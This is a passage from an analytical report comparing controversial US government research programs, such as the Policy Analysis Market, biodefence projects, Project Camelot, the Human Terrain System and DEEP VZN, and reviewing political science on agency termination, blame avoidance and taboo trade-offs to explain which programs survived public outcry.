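*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed on 4 September 2001 that US agencies had been secretly recreating biological threats to study them. Under Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested an incomplete model of a Soviet-designed germ weapon. Under Bacchus, the Pentagon assembled a small production plant to see whether terrorists could build one with commercial equipment. Both projects used harmless substitutes for germs. Under Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence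 Agency planned to reproduce an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

The dispute was mainly about the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but permits defensive research. Government lawyers had approved Clear Vision because its purpose was defensive, but a State Department official thought the treaty prohibited even a partial model of a weapon, whatever the reason for building it. Tucker writes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that several legal scholars agreed with the official, and that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual declarations to other treaty members.

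The Pentagon answered on the day the story appeared. Its spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, explained why the military wanted the anthrax strain, said the United States had not yet made it, and described the legal reviews and congressional briefings, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). She then told reporters, "we plan to proceed". This defence was much better than DARPA's for PAM because it directly addressed the accusation.

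Clarke overstated how careful the oversight was. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Clinton White House had not known the full extent of the projects and that the Pentagon never reported its production plant to the White House. Tucker writes that Congress did not learn when agencies began secret studies that went beyond the government's 1975 guidelines.

The September 11 attacks came a week after the disclosure, and then someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million at the time of the attacks, and the Bush administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. The new Department of Homeland Security set up a centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, whose work included assessing new biological threats. The department later planned to close the centre, but in September 2017 the House of Representatives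 voted to restore the centre's full $60 million budget, according to Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017).

Critics continued to object to the research as it grew. Tucker argued that other countries might take it for a weapons program and respond with their own, and that an insider could steal what the laboratories made. *United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against them. Similar objections helped to restrict gain-of-function research a decade later. But after the anthrax letters, few politicians wanted to cut research on biological attacks.

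The disclosure was also a weaker test than it seems, because only one of the three projects, Jefferson, could still be cancelled. The CIA had ended Clear Vision in 2000, and the Pentagon had finished Bacchus.

### Project Camelot and the cost of offending Chile

The US Army planned Project Camelot in 1964 to study the causes of revolution and insurgency in developing countries. The Special Operations Research Office at American University in Washington was responsible for the project. The office supported the Army's research on counterinsurgency and psychological operations, according to *Project Camelot* (Sztankai, 2024). *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (Hunt, 2007) calls the project's scale and funding unprecedented. A newspaper column, *Camelot Equaled 'Costalot'* (Chamberlain, 1965), described the project as a multimillion-dollar study of the potential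 for internal war in Chile, Argentina, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela.

In December 1964 the office sent scholars a description of Project Camelot and asked whether they were interested in a four-week conference the following August. *Project Camelot and Chile* (1967), an extract from a book edited by Irving Louis Horowitz, reprints the document. The conference never took place as planned. Chileans learned that the US military was paying for research on how their country might fall into civil conflict, and the news caused a diplomatic incident.

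By mid-June 1965 the State Department and the Pentagon were openly fighting over Project Camelot. The State Department had to deal with the offended governments and wanted more control over government research in other countries. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's office cancelled Camelot on 8 July, at the president's direction, while researchers were still planning it. The dispute helps explain why the cancellation came so quickly, because Camelot's opponents already had influence inside the government and did not need to persuade Congress.

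Project Camelot did lasting harm to other researchers. A Chilean sociologist quoted in *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966) said local scholars had once welcomed trained Americans, but "since Camelot we are very careful". The American Anthropological Association later passed a resolution against taking part in "clandestine intelligence activities", according to American University's *Letter in Protest of SORO*. Even so, the Army hired anthropologists again four decades later.

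### Did protest end the Human Terrain System?

The Human Terrain System sent civilian social scientists to advise Army units in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army hoped that commanders who understood local people would use less force. The program deployed more than 30 teams, and its annual budget grew to over $150 million, according to CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015).

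The American Anthropological Association condemned the Army program from the start. It warned that the work endangered both researchers and the people they interviewed, and that the military could use the findings to choose targets, according to Army Times' *725m program army killed found alive growing* (2016). Vanden Brook (2015), in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, also reported fraud and racial and sexual harassment in the program. After problems came to light in 2010, the Army trained staff to fill in time sheets correctly and fired people who had harassed trainees, but kept the program going.

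The Army ended the Human Terrain System (HTS) on 30 September 2014, as most US troops were leaving Afghanistan. It told Inside Higher Ed that "there was no longer a requirement for HTS teams in theater". This explanation is believable because the program had already survived seven years of protest and scandal, and it lost its main users when the troops left. The scandals may also have contributed by giving the Army a reason not to save the program, but its ending does not fit the definition of an abrupt cancellation.

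Reporters later disagreed about whether HTS had ended. Vanden Brook wrote in *Army Set to Expand Program (HTS) it Claims it Killed* (2016) that the Army had misled Congress and might even enlarge the program, citing a congressman, an unnamed defence official and Army documents. The Army Times article relied on documents obtained by the same newspaper, *USA Today*, so it adds little independent support. Davies called this reporting sensational in *Institutional Failure* (2016) and insisted that operations had stopped in September 2014. Given the documents, some successor probably existed, but the Army no longer claimed to need teams on the battlefield.

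### DEEP VZN ended before it collected a sample

DEEP VZN was a five-year project to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced it in October 2021 and chose Washington State University to lead it. Researchers planned to collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, and to help laboratories in Kenya, Senegal, Peru, Vietnam and Thailand identify viruses safely.

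Critics feared that someone collecting viruses might catch a new one in the field, or that a virus might escape from a laboratory. In December 2021, two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to shut the project down, according to BMJ Group. Senators Jim Risch and Lindsey Graham had already written to her with similar doubts.

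USAID tried to save the project by adding stricter safeguards. Risch thanked the agency for these in a May 2023 letter but still thought an aid agency should not be looking for dangerous viruses at all. In July USAID began closing the project and quietly told Senate staff. The public learned of the closure in September. USAID said only that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

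The project's scientists blamed politics. Tom Kawula, one of its leaders, thought critics had confused it with PREDICT, an earlier USAID program that had supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Under pressure from Risch and others, Biden administration terminates WSU-led virus research*. Kawula's university had not taken part in PREDICT, and most of the new samples would have come from dung or other sources that did not require catching animals. Matheny thought it likely that USAID had judged the risks to be greater than the benefits. Both explanations may be right, since the Wuhan connection could have made officials look harder at the risks. USAID also lost little by cancelling the project, because researchers had spent only 6 percent of the budget and had not begun sampling.

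Researchers also disagreed about the scientific case for the project. Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025), in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?*, questioned whether finding viruses in animals speeds up vaccine development. Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala (2026), in *The value of virological research in wildlife*, replied that vaccines are the wrong measure and that the study overlooked the value of basic research. Lipsitch and Aatresh (2026), in *Reply to Lowen et al.*, pointed out that supporters themselves had promised vaccines. Both sides agree that simply cataloguing viruses probably has little direct benefit for public health, which weakens the case for DEEP VZN's sampling but not for its work on laboratory safety.

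The project might not have lasted its full term in any case. In 2025 the Trump administration ended about 83 percent of USAID's programs and effectively dismantled the agency (Mirugwe 2026, *The cost of blind spots*).

### Which comparisons are closest?

NIMD and TIA are the best pair to compare. They ran at the same time with similar aims and some of the same contractors, and the same Congress decided what happened to them. But NIMD was smaller and less famous, did not involve Poindexter, and was funded from a protected budget. One comparison is not enough to tell which of those differences saved NIMD.

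ACE had much the same purpose as PAM, and one of its teams used the same technique and included PAM's best-known designer. However, ACE began seven years later at a different agency, and no senator attacked it. It shows that officials could fund this kind of forecasting without causing an outcry, but we cannot tell whether ACE would have survived one.

DEEP VZN is a fairly close match for gain-of-function research, since critics of both feared a laboratory accident and pointed to Wuhan. The main differences are that DEEP VZN's scientists meant to collect natural viruses rather than strengthen them, and that USAID could stop the work by closing a single project. Camelot, like PAM, was a Pentagon project that offended foreigners and ended before it properly began. This match is looser because Camelot was far larger for its time and its strongest opponent in Washington was another department.

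The biodefence projects only loosely resemble the three main cases, because the attacks of 2001 changed the politics before opponents had time to organise. The Human Terrain System resembles those cases least of all, because the Army ran it mainly as a wartime service for commanders and spent nearly a thousand times as much on it as DARPA planned to spend on PAM's second phase.

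## How often do government programs end, and what predicts it statistically?

Political scientists have studied how often government programs end by listing every agency they could find and recording when each one closed. About 59 percent of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of 1997. An agency's risk of closing depended heavily on politics, especially on whether its opponents had come to power and whether a statute protected it. But these studies count whole agencies or statutory programs, so they offer only indirect evidence about a single research project that has become an embarrassment.

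### How to read a hazard rate

The basic measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a program still alive at the start of a year ends during that year. Even a small yearly chance builds up over time. A program with a 1 percent chance of termination each year has a 99 percent chance of getting through each year, so its chance of surviving ten years is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times. The same method works for any yearly rate:

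- Termination at 1 percent a year: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or about 10 percent over ten years.
- Restructuring or termination at 4.5 percent a year: 1 − 0.955¹⁰ = 0.369, or about 37 percent over ten years.

The second result is lower than ten times 4.5 percent because each program counts only once. If officials restructure a program for the first time in its third year, it can't have a first restructuring in a later year.

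Researchers use hazard rates because many agencies still exist when a study stops. An agency founded in 1990 and still open in 1997 has lasted at least seven years, but its final age is unknown. Leaving out such agencies would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis, the statistical method used in all these studies, counts the agency as having spent seven years at risk of ending without having ended.

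Most of the studies use a version called the Cox model. It assumes all agencies share an underlying hazard that changes with age, and that each characteristic multiplies that hazard by some factor. If the underlying hazard is 4 percent a year and legal protection halves it, an agency's chance of ending within ten years falls from about 34 percent to 18 percent.

### Why agencies used to look immortal

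In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of 421 US agencies had ended. But he counted only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that began and ended between those dates. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by using the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists closed agencies as well as current ones.

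Lewis found 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards, of which 251 (59 percent) had ended by the close of 1997. The paper's abstract and text both say 62 percent, which appears to be a slip. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004), a follow-up using nearly the same data, reports 250 of 423, also 59 percent. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) removed temporary agencies and corrected some errors, which left 227 endings among 398 agencies, or 57 percent.

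The risk in any one year was much lower than these totals. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), an average of 3.9 percent a year.

Many of these endings did not stop the agencies' work. Lewis left out agencies that were only renamed or moved intact, but counted those that lost their name, location and original functions, even if much of their work continued elsewhere. For example, the government eliminated four smaller narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, so the data include four endings from a time when it was expanding its efforts against drugs.

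### Political opponents and legal protection

Lewis expected an agency's opponents to try to close it once they gained power. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics is an example, though it was founded before 1946 and so is not in the data. Its cotton price forecasts had angered some members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies.

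The statistics support this explanation. Each row of the table gives the effect of one condition when the others are held constant.

| Condition | Effect on an agency's yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| The president belongs to a different party from the one in office when the agency began | About 67 percent higher |
| One party controls both Congress and the presidency | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
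| Congress created the agency by statute, instead of the executive creating it | About half as high |

The wartime figure partly reflects presidents reorganising the government to fight, so it does not mean that wars made agencies unpopular.

An agency was most at risk of being terminated when one party had created it while controlling both branches and the other party then took control of both. Lewis's estimates imply that its yearly risk was then about 2.8 times what it had been under its creators. Lewis reports a larger increase, 236 percent, but that figure also includes the effect of one party controlling both branches.

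*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found a similar pattern among programs, which are closer to research projects than whole agencies are. It followed 2,059 federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and concluded that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected how long a program lasted and how much money it received.

### Does insulation from the president help?

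Congress sometimes limits a president's control over an agency, for instance by giving its leaders fixed terms or by letting it avoid the usual White House review of its budget. Lewis's 2004 study found that agencies with such protections lasted longer. These are its estimates of the chance that an agency survives 50 years:

| Feature | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | Close to 60 percent | 20 percent |
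| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35 percent | 25 percent |
| The agency regulates others | About 48 percent | 25 percent |

The last row describes what an agency does, so a research body could not gain that advantage by changing its legal structure. The 50-year figures are partly extrapolated, because only agencies founded in the first two years of the data could have been observed for that long. Agencies often have several of these protections at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

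Lewis argues that insulated agencies survive because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants. Lewis assumes this link without measuring it, because no common measure of agencies' policies exists. If the argument is right, insulation offers little protection when Congress turns hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, was created by statute and did not answer to the president. Republicans closed it in 1995 after winning control of Congress. Their leaders said they wanted to save money, but many members resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care.

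### Why risk might rise before it falls

Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being terminated starts low, rises for some years and then declines. An older theory held that agencies are most vulnerable when they are new and become safer as they gain supporters. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians do not know how troublesome a new agency will be. They learn from occasional bad news about failures or about the agency acting against their wishes.

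Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until the evidence is strong. They add up the damage the agency has caused them and subtract what an average agency would have caused by the same age. They close the agency when the difference passes a threshold, which is higher than the cost of closure because waiting gives them more information.

Suppose an average agency has one damaging failure every five years, or 0.2 a year. Politicians lose one unit of support with each failure, and the threshold for closing an agency is 2.5 units more than they would lose with an average one. An agency with three failures in its first two years has an excess of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, so politicians close it. If the same three failures were spread over ten years, the excess would be only 3 − 2 = 1, and they would keep it.

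The risk of closure is low at first because a very young agency has rarely had time to accumulate enough bad news for politicians to close it. The risk rises as the worst agencies' failures become known. Once politicians have closed those agencies, most of the remaining ones seldom fail, so the risk falls again.

The data fit a rise and then a fall in risk only moderately well. Carpenter and Lewis found that this pattern fitted much better than a steady decline. They also estimated the risk separately for each of the first 20 years, and found that an agency was about twice as likely to end in its fifth year as in its first. But if the two years were equally risky, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. The estimate for the nineteenth year was as high as any of the early ones.

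The age at which the risk of termination peaks is also uncertain. It is given as five years in the article's abstract and 12 in its conclusion, while the year-by-year estimates are highest in years two and five. The article therefore doesn't give managers a single age to treat as the most dangerous.

The model also predicts that agencies are less likely to be closed when the government is short of money, because closing them is expensive at first. Agencies did end less often in years with large budget deficits, though the effect was weaker after the researchers controlled for the number of new agencies created each year.

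The cost of closure is the most useful part of the model for a small research project. DARPA could end the Policy Analysis Market with a notice to one contractor, so the project's threshold for closure would have been very low, and one morning of bad news could have been enough to cross it. This extends the model, which Carpenter and Lewis tested only on agencies. They also predicted that closures would come soon after visible failures, but they did not test this and suggested that others collect data on scandals, congressional hearings and news reports.

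### Ministers and newspapers in Britain

British governments usually control Parliament, so they can abolish a public body more easily than a US president can abolish an agency that Congress created. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) studied 723 bodies that operated at some distance from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They counted 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, or about 7.4 percent a year. This is nearly twice the US average, but the rates are not directly comparable because Greasley and Hanretty were freer in counting mergers and replacements as endings. Almost half of their observations also came from advisory bodies, which often had few staff and no budget of their own.

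In any given year, regulators were about half as likely to be closed as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty think governments hesitate to close a regulator because investors might stop trusting the government's promises. Expert advisory bodies also seemed somewhat safer than representative ones, but that difference could have been due to chance.

A public body was no more likely to end under a government whose politics differed sharply from those of its founders. The researchers suggest that parties may spare public bodies created by their rivals in the hope that their own will be spared later, or that public bodies adapt to new governments well enough to avoid closure.

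*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) found more political conflict in a different group, the executive agencies that deliver services for government departments. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to end agencies created by earlier ministers, and did so more often when an agency received heavy media attention. The two British studies may both be right, because a new minister can still want to stand out from a predecessor in the same party, and executive agencies have less independence than the bodies in the other study.

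Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than those that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to end. However, James and colleagues measured performance against official targets, and an agency can meet those while failing at something the public cares about more.

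Media attention can also protect an agency. Bertelli and Sinclair (2015), in *Mass administrative reorganization, media attention, and the paradox of information*, examined a large reorganisation by the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition that took power in Britain in 2010. Agencies that featured prominently in newspapers popular with the government's core supporters were less likely to be closed. Prominence in newspapers read by Liberal Democrat supporters did not have this effect. Greater coverage overall made an agency's fate harder to predict.

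These findings suggest that an agency's survival depends partly on who is paying attention to it, as well as on how much attention it gets. A minister has little to gain from closing something that loyal voters value, but may gain from publicly closing a predecessor's agency. Neither study isolates the effect of scandal, since an agency can be in the news for many reasons.

The case of OFLOT, the regulator of Britain's National Lottery, shows how scandal can lead to closure. A parliamentary committee criticised it in 1997, its head resigned after a libel case the next year, and the new Labour government then replaced it with a commission. Britain's Food Standards Agency survived reported plans to abolish it in 2010 but lost its responsibility for food labelling. A study that records only closures would miss that loss.

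Even with all its variables, Greasley and Hanretty's model predicted only moderately well which bodies would last. Given two bodies, it identified the longer-lived one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

### Can the older data explain the closures of 2025 and 2026?

The data in these studies stop well before the US closures of 2025 and 2026. The most recent series, in *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, covers every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014. The paper argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove constraints their predecessors built in.

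The 2025 closures followed the arrival of a new president from the other party with a friendly Congress, a change that Lewis linked to a higher risk of closure. But Lewis mostly studied agencies that ended one at a time, and closing many at once may work differently. Bertelli and Sinclair (2018), in *Democratic Accountability and the Politics of Mass Administrative Reorganization*, argue that governments have different incentives in a mass reorganisation, and make separate decisions about an agency's independence, its structure and where its work should go. In the British reorganisation they studied, the influence of party conflict did not show up at all when they looked only at whether an agency survived. It would therefore be unwise to use the older yearly rates to forecast which US agencies will close next.

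### The missing data on research projects

Lewis's data exclude research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and any program or office too small to be listed in the government directory. All three main cases fall outside the years the data cover, and the data would have excluded them anyway because none was an agency.

The British data include some research bodies. The government dissolved one of them, the Apple and Pear Research Council, in 2003 after the industry shrank and a review criticised its performance. The data also include the Medical Research Council, which funds many studies and would count as a survivor even if it had dropped several of them after public protests.

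To measure how much public controversy raises the risk of cancellation, researchers would need a complete list of projects, with the dates of any controversy and any closure. The list would also have to be very long. If 1 percent of 1,000 projects became controversial, there would be only ten cases to study. If five of those were cancelled, the true cancellation rate for controversial projects could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

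## What separates the programs that survived from those that did not?

The two programs that outlasted a national controversy each had a military user who wanted the results. Most of the programs that officials stopped had no such user, and three of them had not yet begun the work that people objected to. This pattern makes sense, but the evidence is thin because it comes from nine hand-picked cases.

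Three ideas from political science and psychology help explain why an official might give up a program under attack, though none was originally about research programs.

### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The argument applies well to security research because the successes of such research are hard to see. An official who funds a forecast that helps prevent a coup gets no thanks, while a sample bet on an assassination can be widely reported the next morning.

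Weaver argues that politicians protect themselves by keeping a subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else or joining the critics. Paul Wolfowitz joined the critics of the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) when he told senators that he shared their shock. Lawmakers kept the surviving tools of Total Information Awareness (TIA) off the public agenda by describing them only in a classified annex. John Poindexter's departure looks like scapegoating, though he had made both programs harder to defend.

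DARPA's director is not elected, so Weaver's argument applies to him only indirectly. But an agency head depends on Congress for funding, which an angry senator can threaten.

It is also unclear how often voters punish politicians in the way they fear. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, pointed to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare, even though scholars had considered such cuts electorally risky. Officials may likewise overestimate the political damage from a controversial study and cancel more programs than the actual risk justifies. This would still fit Weaver's argument, because people act on the blame they expect.

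### Why some programs cause outrage

Some programs attract much more blame than others, which blame avoidance does not explain. Part of the reason may be that they involve taboo trade-offs, exchanges of something held sacred, such as a life, for money. Fiske and Tetlock pointed out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive even to be asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country.

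Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested this idea on students from campus political groups. The students judged 14 transactions on seven-point scales. Five were ordinary purchases, such as a house or a doctor's care, and nine were taboo, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo transactions, but libertarians were hardly annoyed. That result is tentative because only 12 libertarians took part, but it suggests why people used to thinking in prices might not foresee how the public will react to a new market.

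The anger also extended to people who tolerated the idea. The researchers asked students how they would react to a student politician who refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. Students who were more outraged by the taboo transactions tended to judge the politician more harshly, though the correlations were modest (0.29 and 0.36 for two components of outrage). This suggests why a senior official might hurry to disown a project that someone else designed.

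In another experiment, 228 people read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In half the versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend it on equipment and salaries. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy. The researchers call this second choice a tragic trade-off, because both options involve something sacred. They also varied what Robert chose and how long he took to decide. The table gives readers' average outrage at his decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

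| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, gives up the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money, does not save Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny, not the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy, not Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Readers of an invented story were angrier at Robert when he took longer to choose between a child and money, even if he saved the child in the end. They were more forgiving when he took longer to choose between two children. Because the story was invented, their ratings don't show how much anger a real official would face.

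PAM came closest to a taboo trade-off because traders might have profited from a death. Meirowitz and Tucker record that newspapers called it "grotesque", a word that expresses disgust more than doubt about the market's accuracy. People might have been angrier if the Pentagon had spent weeks weighing the market's benefits. Gain-of-function research is closer to a tragic trade-off, since it might help prevent a pandemic or might start one. A long review is a respectable response to such a choice, and the one the government began in 2014 took three years. The experiments on taboo and tragic trade-offs therefore fit both cases. But PAM was also much easier to drop, so the contrast does not show that the taboo made the difference.

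According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. The intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), went beyond presentation and mostly did without bets.

### When an event elsewhere changes the politics

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much to develop the idea. Such events reveal harm, mobilise people to demand a response and open a "window of opportunity" for new policy, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, but how they work varies over time and between fields.

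Attacks and accidents had different effects across the nine cases. The anthrax letters of 2001 helped biodefence research to grow just after reporters had exposed its most controversial projects. The laboratory accidents of 2014 led to a pause in gain-of-function research, although none involved a gain-of-function experiment. The September 11 attacks led DARPA to create TIA but did not prevent its cancellation two years later.

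COVID-19 fits the original idea less well because it lasted for years. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) refined the concept for long crises. The pandemic affected gain-of-function policy slowly, with the main new restrictions coming in 2024 and 2025.

Focusing events do not explain what happened to PAM or Project Camelot. Neither program followed a disaster, and in both cases the controversy was about the program's planned work.

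### A rule for when officials give up

These ideas fit into a simple rule. An official stops a program when:

**expected blame for keeping it > its value to that official + the cost of stopping it**

Expected blame is the chance that keeping the program will lead to blame, multiplied by the damage that blame would do. A taboo trade-off increases the damage, and a focusing event can increase the chance of blame. The drawbacks of stopping the program include compensation for contractors, protests from users and any blame for leaving the public less safe.

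The numbers in this example are invented. An official runs a small forecasting project that is worth 3 points of political standing to them. They would lose 1 point by stopping it and 60 points in a national scandal over it.

- Before anyone notices the project, the chance of a scandal is 2 percent. Expected blame is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, which is less than 4, so the official keeps it.
- After a senator denounces it, the chance is 90 percent. Expected blame is 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the official stops it.
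- If the official removes the offensive part, the damage falls to 10 points. Expected blame is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is still more than 4, so the official stops the project anyway.
- If army commanders rely on the project, it might be worth 40 points and cost 20 to stop. The total of 60 is more than 54, so the official keeps it even without removing anything.

In this example, a reform that removes most of the offence still doesn't save a project that the official hardly values. The rule's result also depends on who decides, because officials can value the same program very differently. TIA's tools were worth more to senators who worked on foreign intelligence than to those worried about domestic searches, and the 2003 law gave something to both groups.

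The rule's weakness is that, after any cancellation, one can say the expected blame must have been high. To test the rule, we need facts that outsiders could have observed before the decision, such as whether another agency was using the results.

### How the nine programs compare

The table covers the three main cases and the six comparison programs. Where the sponsor gave only a total cost, the yearly figure is that total divided by the program's planned length in years. The columns on users and on removing the offending part depend partly on judgment.

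| Program | Time from national controversy to stop | Who decided | Yearly cost | Stage | Did an agency depend on the results? | Harm or accident? | Could the offending part be removed? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | 1 day | Pentagon leaders | About $0.4 million | A month before its first trial | No | None | Yes | Its technique, later used in ACE |
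| Total Information Awareness | 10 months | Congress | $137.5 million | Research and early tests | Partly: nine agencies were testing tools | None found | Partly | Four DARPA projects and some secret tools |
| Gain-of-function research | About 4 months in 2014 | White House and health department | Unknown | Established research | Partly: government used some findings | Accidents in other work; link to COVID-19 disputed | Only with a workable definition | Work outside the restrictions; about 40 projects on hold |
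| ACE | No national controversy | Nobody stopped it | Unknown | Completed | No | None | Already left out | Data and forecasting methods |
| Novel Intelligence from Massive Data | No national controversy | Nobody stopped it | About $18 million | Research | Unknown | None known | Never tested | Program outlived TIA |
| Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson | Not stopped | Pentagon chose to proceed | Unknown | Two finished, one planned | Yes: the military, for vaccine testing | None known | No | Expanded threat research |
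| Project Camelot | About a month | Defense secretary's office, at the president's direction | About $1.5 million planned | Planning | No | Diplomatic incident | Unclear | Nothing known |
| Human Terrain System | 7 years, mainly for another reason | US Army | Over $150 million at its peak | In use | Yes, until troops left | Fraud and harassment | Partly | Probably a successor |
| DEEP VZN | About 19 months | US foreign aid agency | $25 million planned | Before sampling | No | None | Partly | Nothing known |

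Officials stopped five of these programs at least partly because of a controversy: PAM, TIA, gain-of-function research, Camelot and DEEP VZN. The biodefence projects and the Human Terrain System (HTS) outlasted their controversies. ACE and Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD) never faced a national controversy, so we can learn from them how a program might avoid an outcry but not how it might survive one.

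### Did an ugly description or a distrusted leader matter?

Critics could describe each of the five stopped programs in one offensive line: betting on terrorism, spying on everyone, making viruses deadlier, planning for unrest in Chile, and hunting for the next pandemic.

The biodefence projects show that an alarming summary is not enough to end a program. "The CIA secretly built a model of a germ weapon" is as alarming as anything the senators said about PAM, yet the Pentagon announced that it would continue the work. HTS also survived for years after anthropologists condemned it. NIMD could have attracted the same headlines as TIA, but few journalists outside the field wrote about it.

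A public outcry may therefore require an ugly summary of the program, but the summary may not determine how the outcry ends. Even the first point is hard to test, because critics write the summary, and their version makes any program look worse.

A distrusted leader is a weaker predictor. Poindexter hurt both PAM and TIA, but they belonged to the same office, so they count as little more than one case. Camelot, DEEP VZN and the 2014 pause in gain-of-function research contradict this explanation, since none involved a notorious leader. DEEP VZN suffered from its supposed connection with Wuhan, however, so distrust of an institution may have a similar effect.

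### Did users protect programs better than money did?

A powerful user is the most promising predictor of survival. Army commanders wanted the Human Terrain teams, and the Army kept the program through seven years of protest and scandal, then ended it when the troops were leaving. The military also had a direct interest in knowing whether its anthrax vaccine worked against the altered Russian strain. PAM, Camelot and DEEP VZN had no comparable user when officials cancelled them.

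There is direct evidence that PAM lacked a committed user. Hanson writes that the team considered running the markets inside government agencies instead of opening them to the public. It decided against this partly because no single agency was strongly interested in working with it, and partly because the law made conditional payments between agencies difficult. The lack of a committed user left PAM without a defender and helped push it towards the public design that senators found offensive.

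Having users does not by itself explain which programs survived. ACE finished its planned run though intelligence agencies made little use of it. Nine military and intelligence organisations were testing TIA's tools, yet Congress closed the office that ran it. Some of the tools then reportedly moved to intelligence agencies, so having users may have protected parts of the research without protecting the program.

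Small size is a much weaker predictor of cancellation. PAM was tiny, but Congress closed TIA, which cost more than 300 times as much per year. DEEP VZN's planned budget was larger than NIMD's, and only NIMD survived. Officials also cancelled Camelot, which was unusually large for a social science project of its time.

The stage of a program's work matters more to its survival than its budget. PAM was cancelled before it opened for trading, Camelot while it was still in planning, and DEEP VZN before it had collected a sample, so stopping them wasted little finished work and disappointed few people. Jefferson is the main exception. The Pentagon had not yet made the anthrax strain when reporters revealed the plan, but it refused to stop. Gain-of-function research is the opposite exception, because the government paused it when the field was already well established.

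The effect of having users is also hard to separate from the effect of a program's stage. A program that has run for years has had time to find people who need it, while one still being planned can only promise results. Having users may therefore be a result of survival as well as a cause.

### Did secrecy or legal protection help?

Secrecy seems to have protected some of the work that began under TIA, and NIMD benefited from obscurity.

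But programs did not need secrecy to survive, and it did not always protect them. HTS and ACE operated openly and lasted for years. The intelligence agencies' classified prediction market lost its funding even though it attracted no outcry. Secrecy also made the biodefence projects harder to defend when reporters found them, because the United States had not declared them to other treaty members.

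The true effect could be larger or smaller than these cases suggest, because we can study only secret programs that somebody revealed. Many others may have continued without trouble or ended without explanation.

A founding statute roughly halves an agency's yearly risk of ending, according to statistical research on US agencies. The nine cases can't test whether a statute would protect research programs in the same way, because none of these programs had its own. The closest example is the 2003 decision on TIA, in which negotiators spared four projects by name in the record. This gave the projects a legal basis for continuing, but the privacy research in one of them still ended.

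### Did a quick reply or a change of government matter?

The Pentagon defended the biodefence projects on the day they were disclosed. DARPA also responded to the senators' press conference the same day, but PAM was cancelled the next day, so speed alone does not explain why only the biodefence projects survived.

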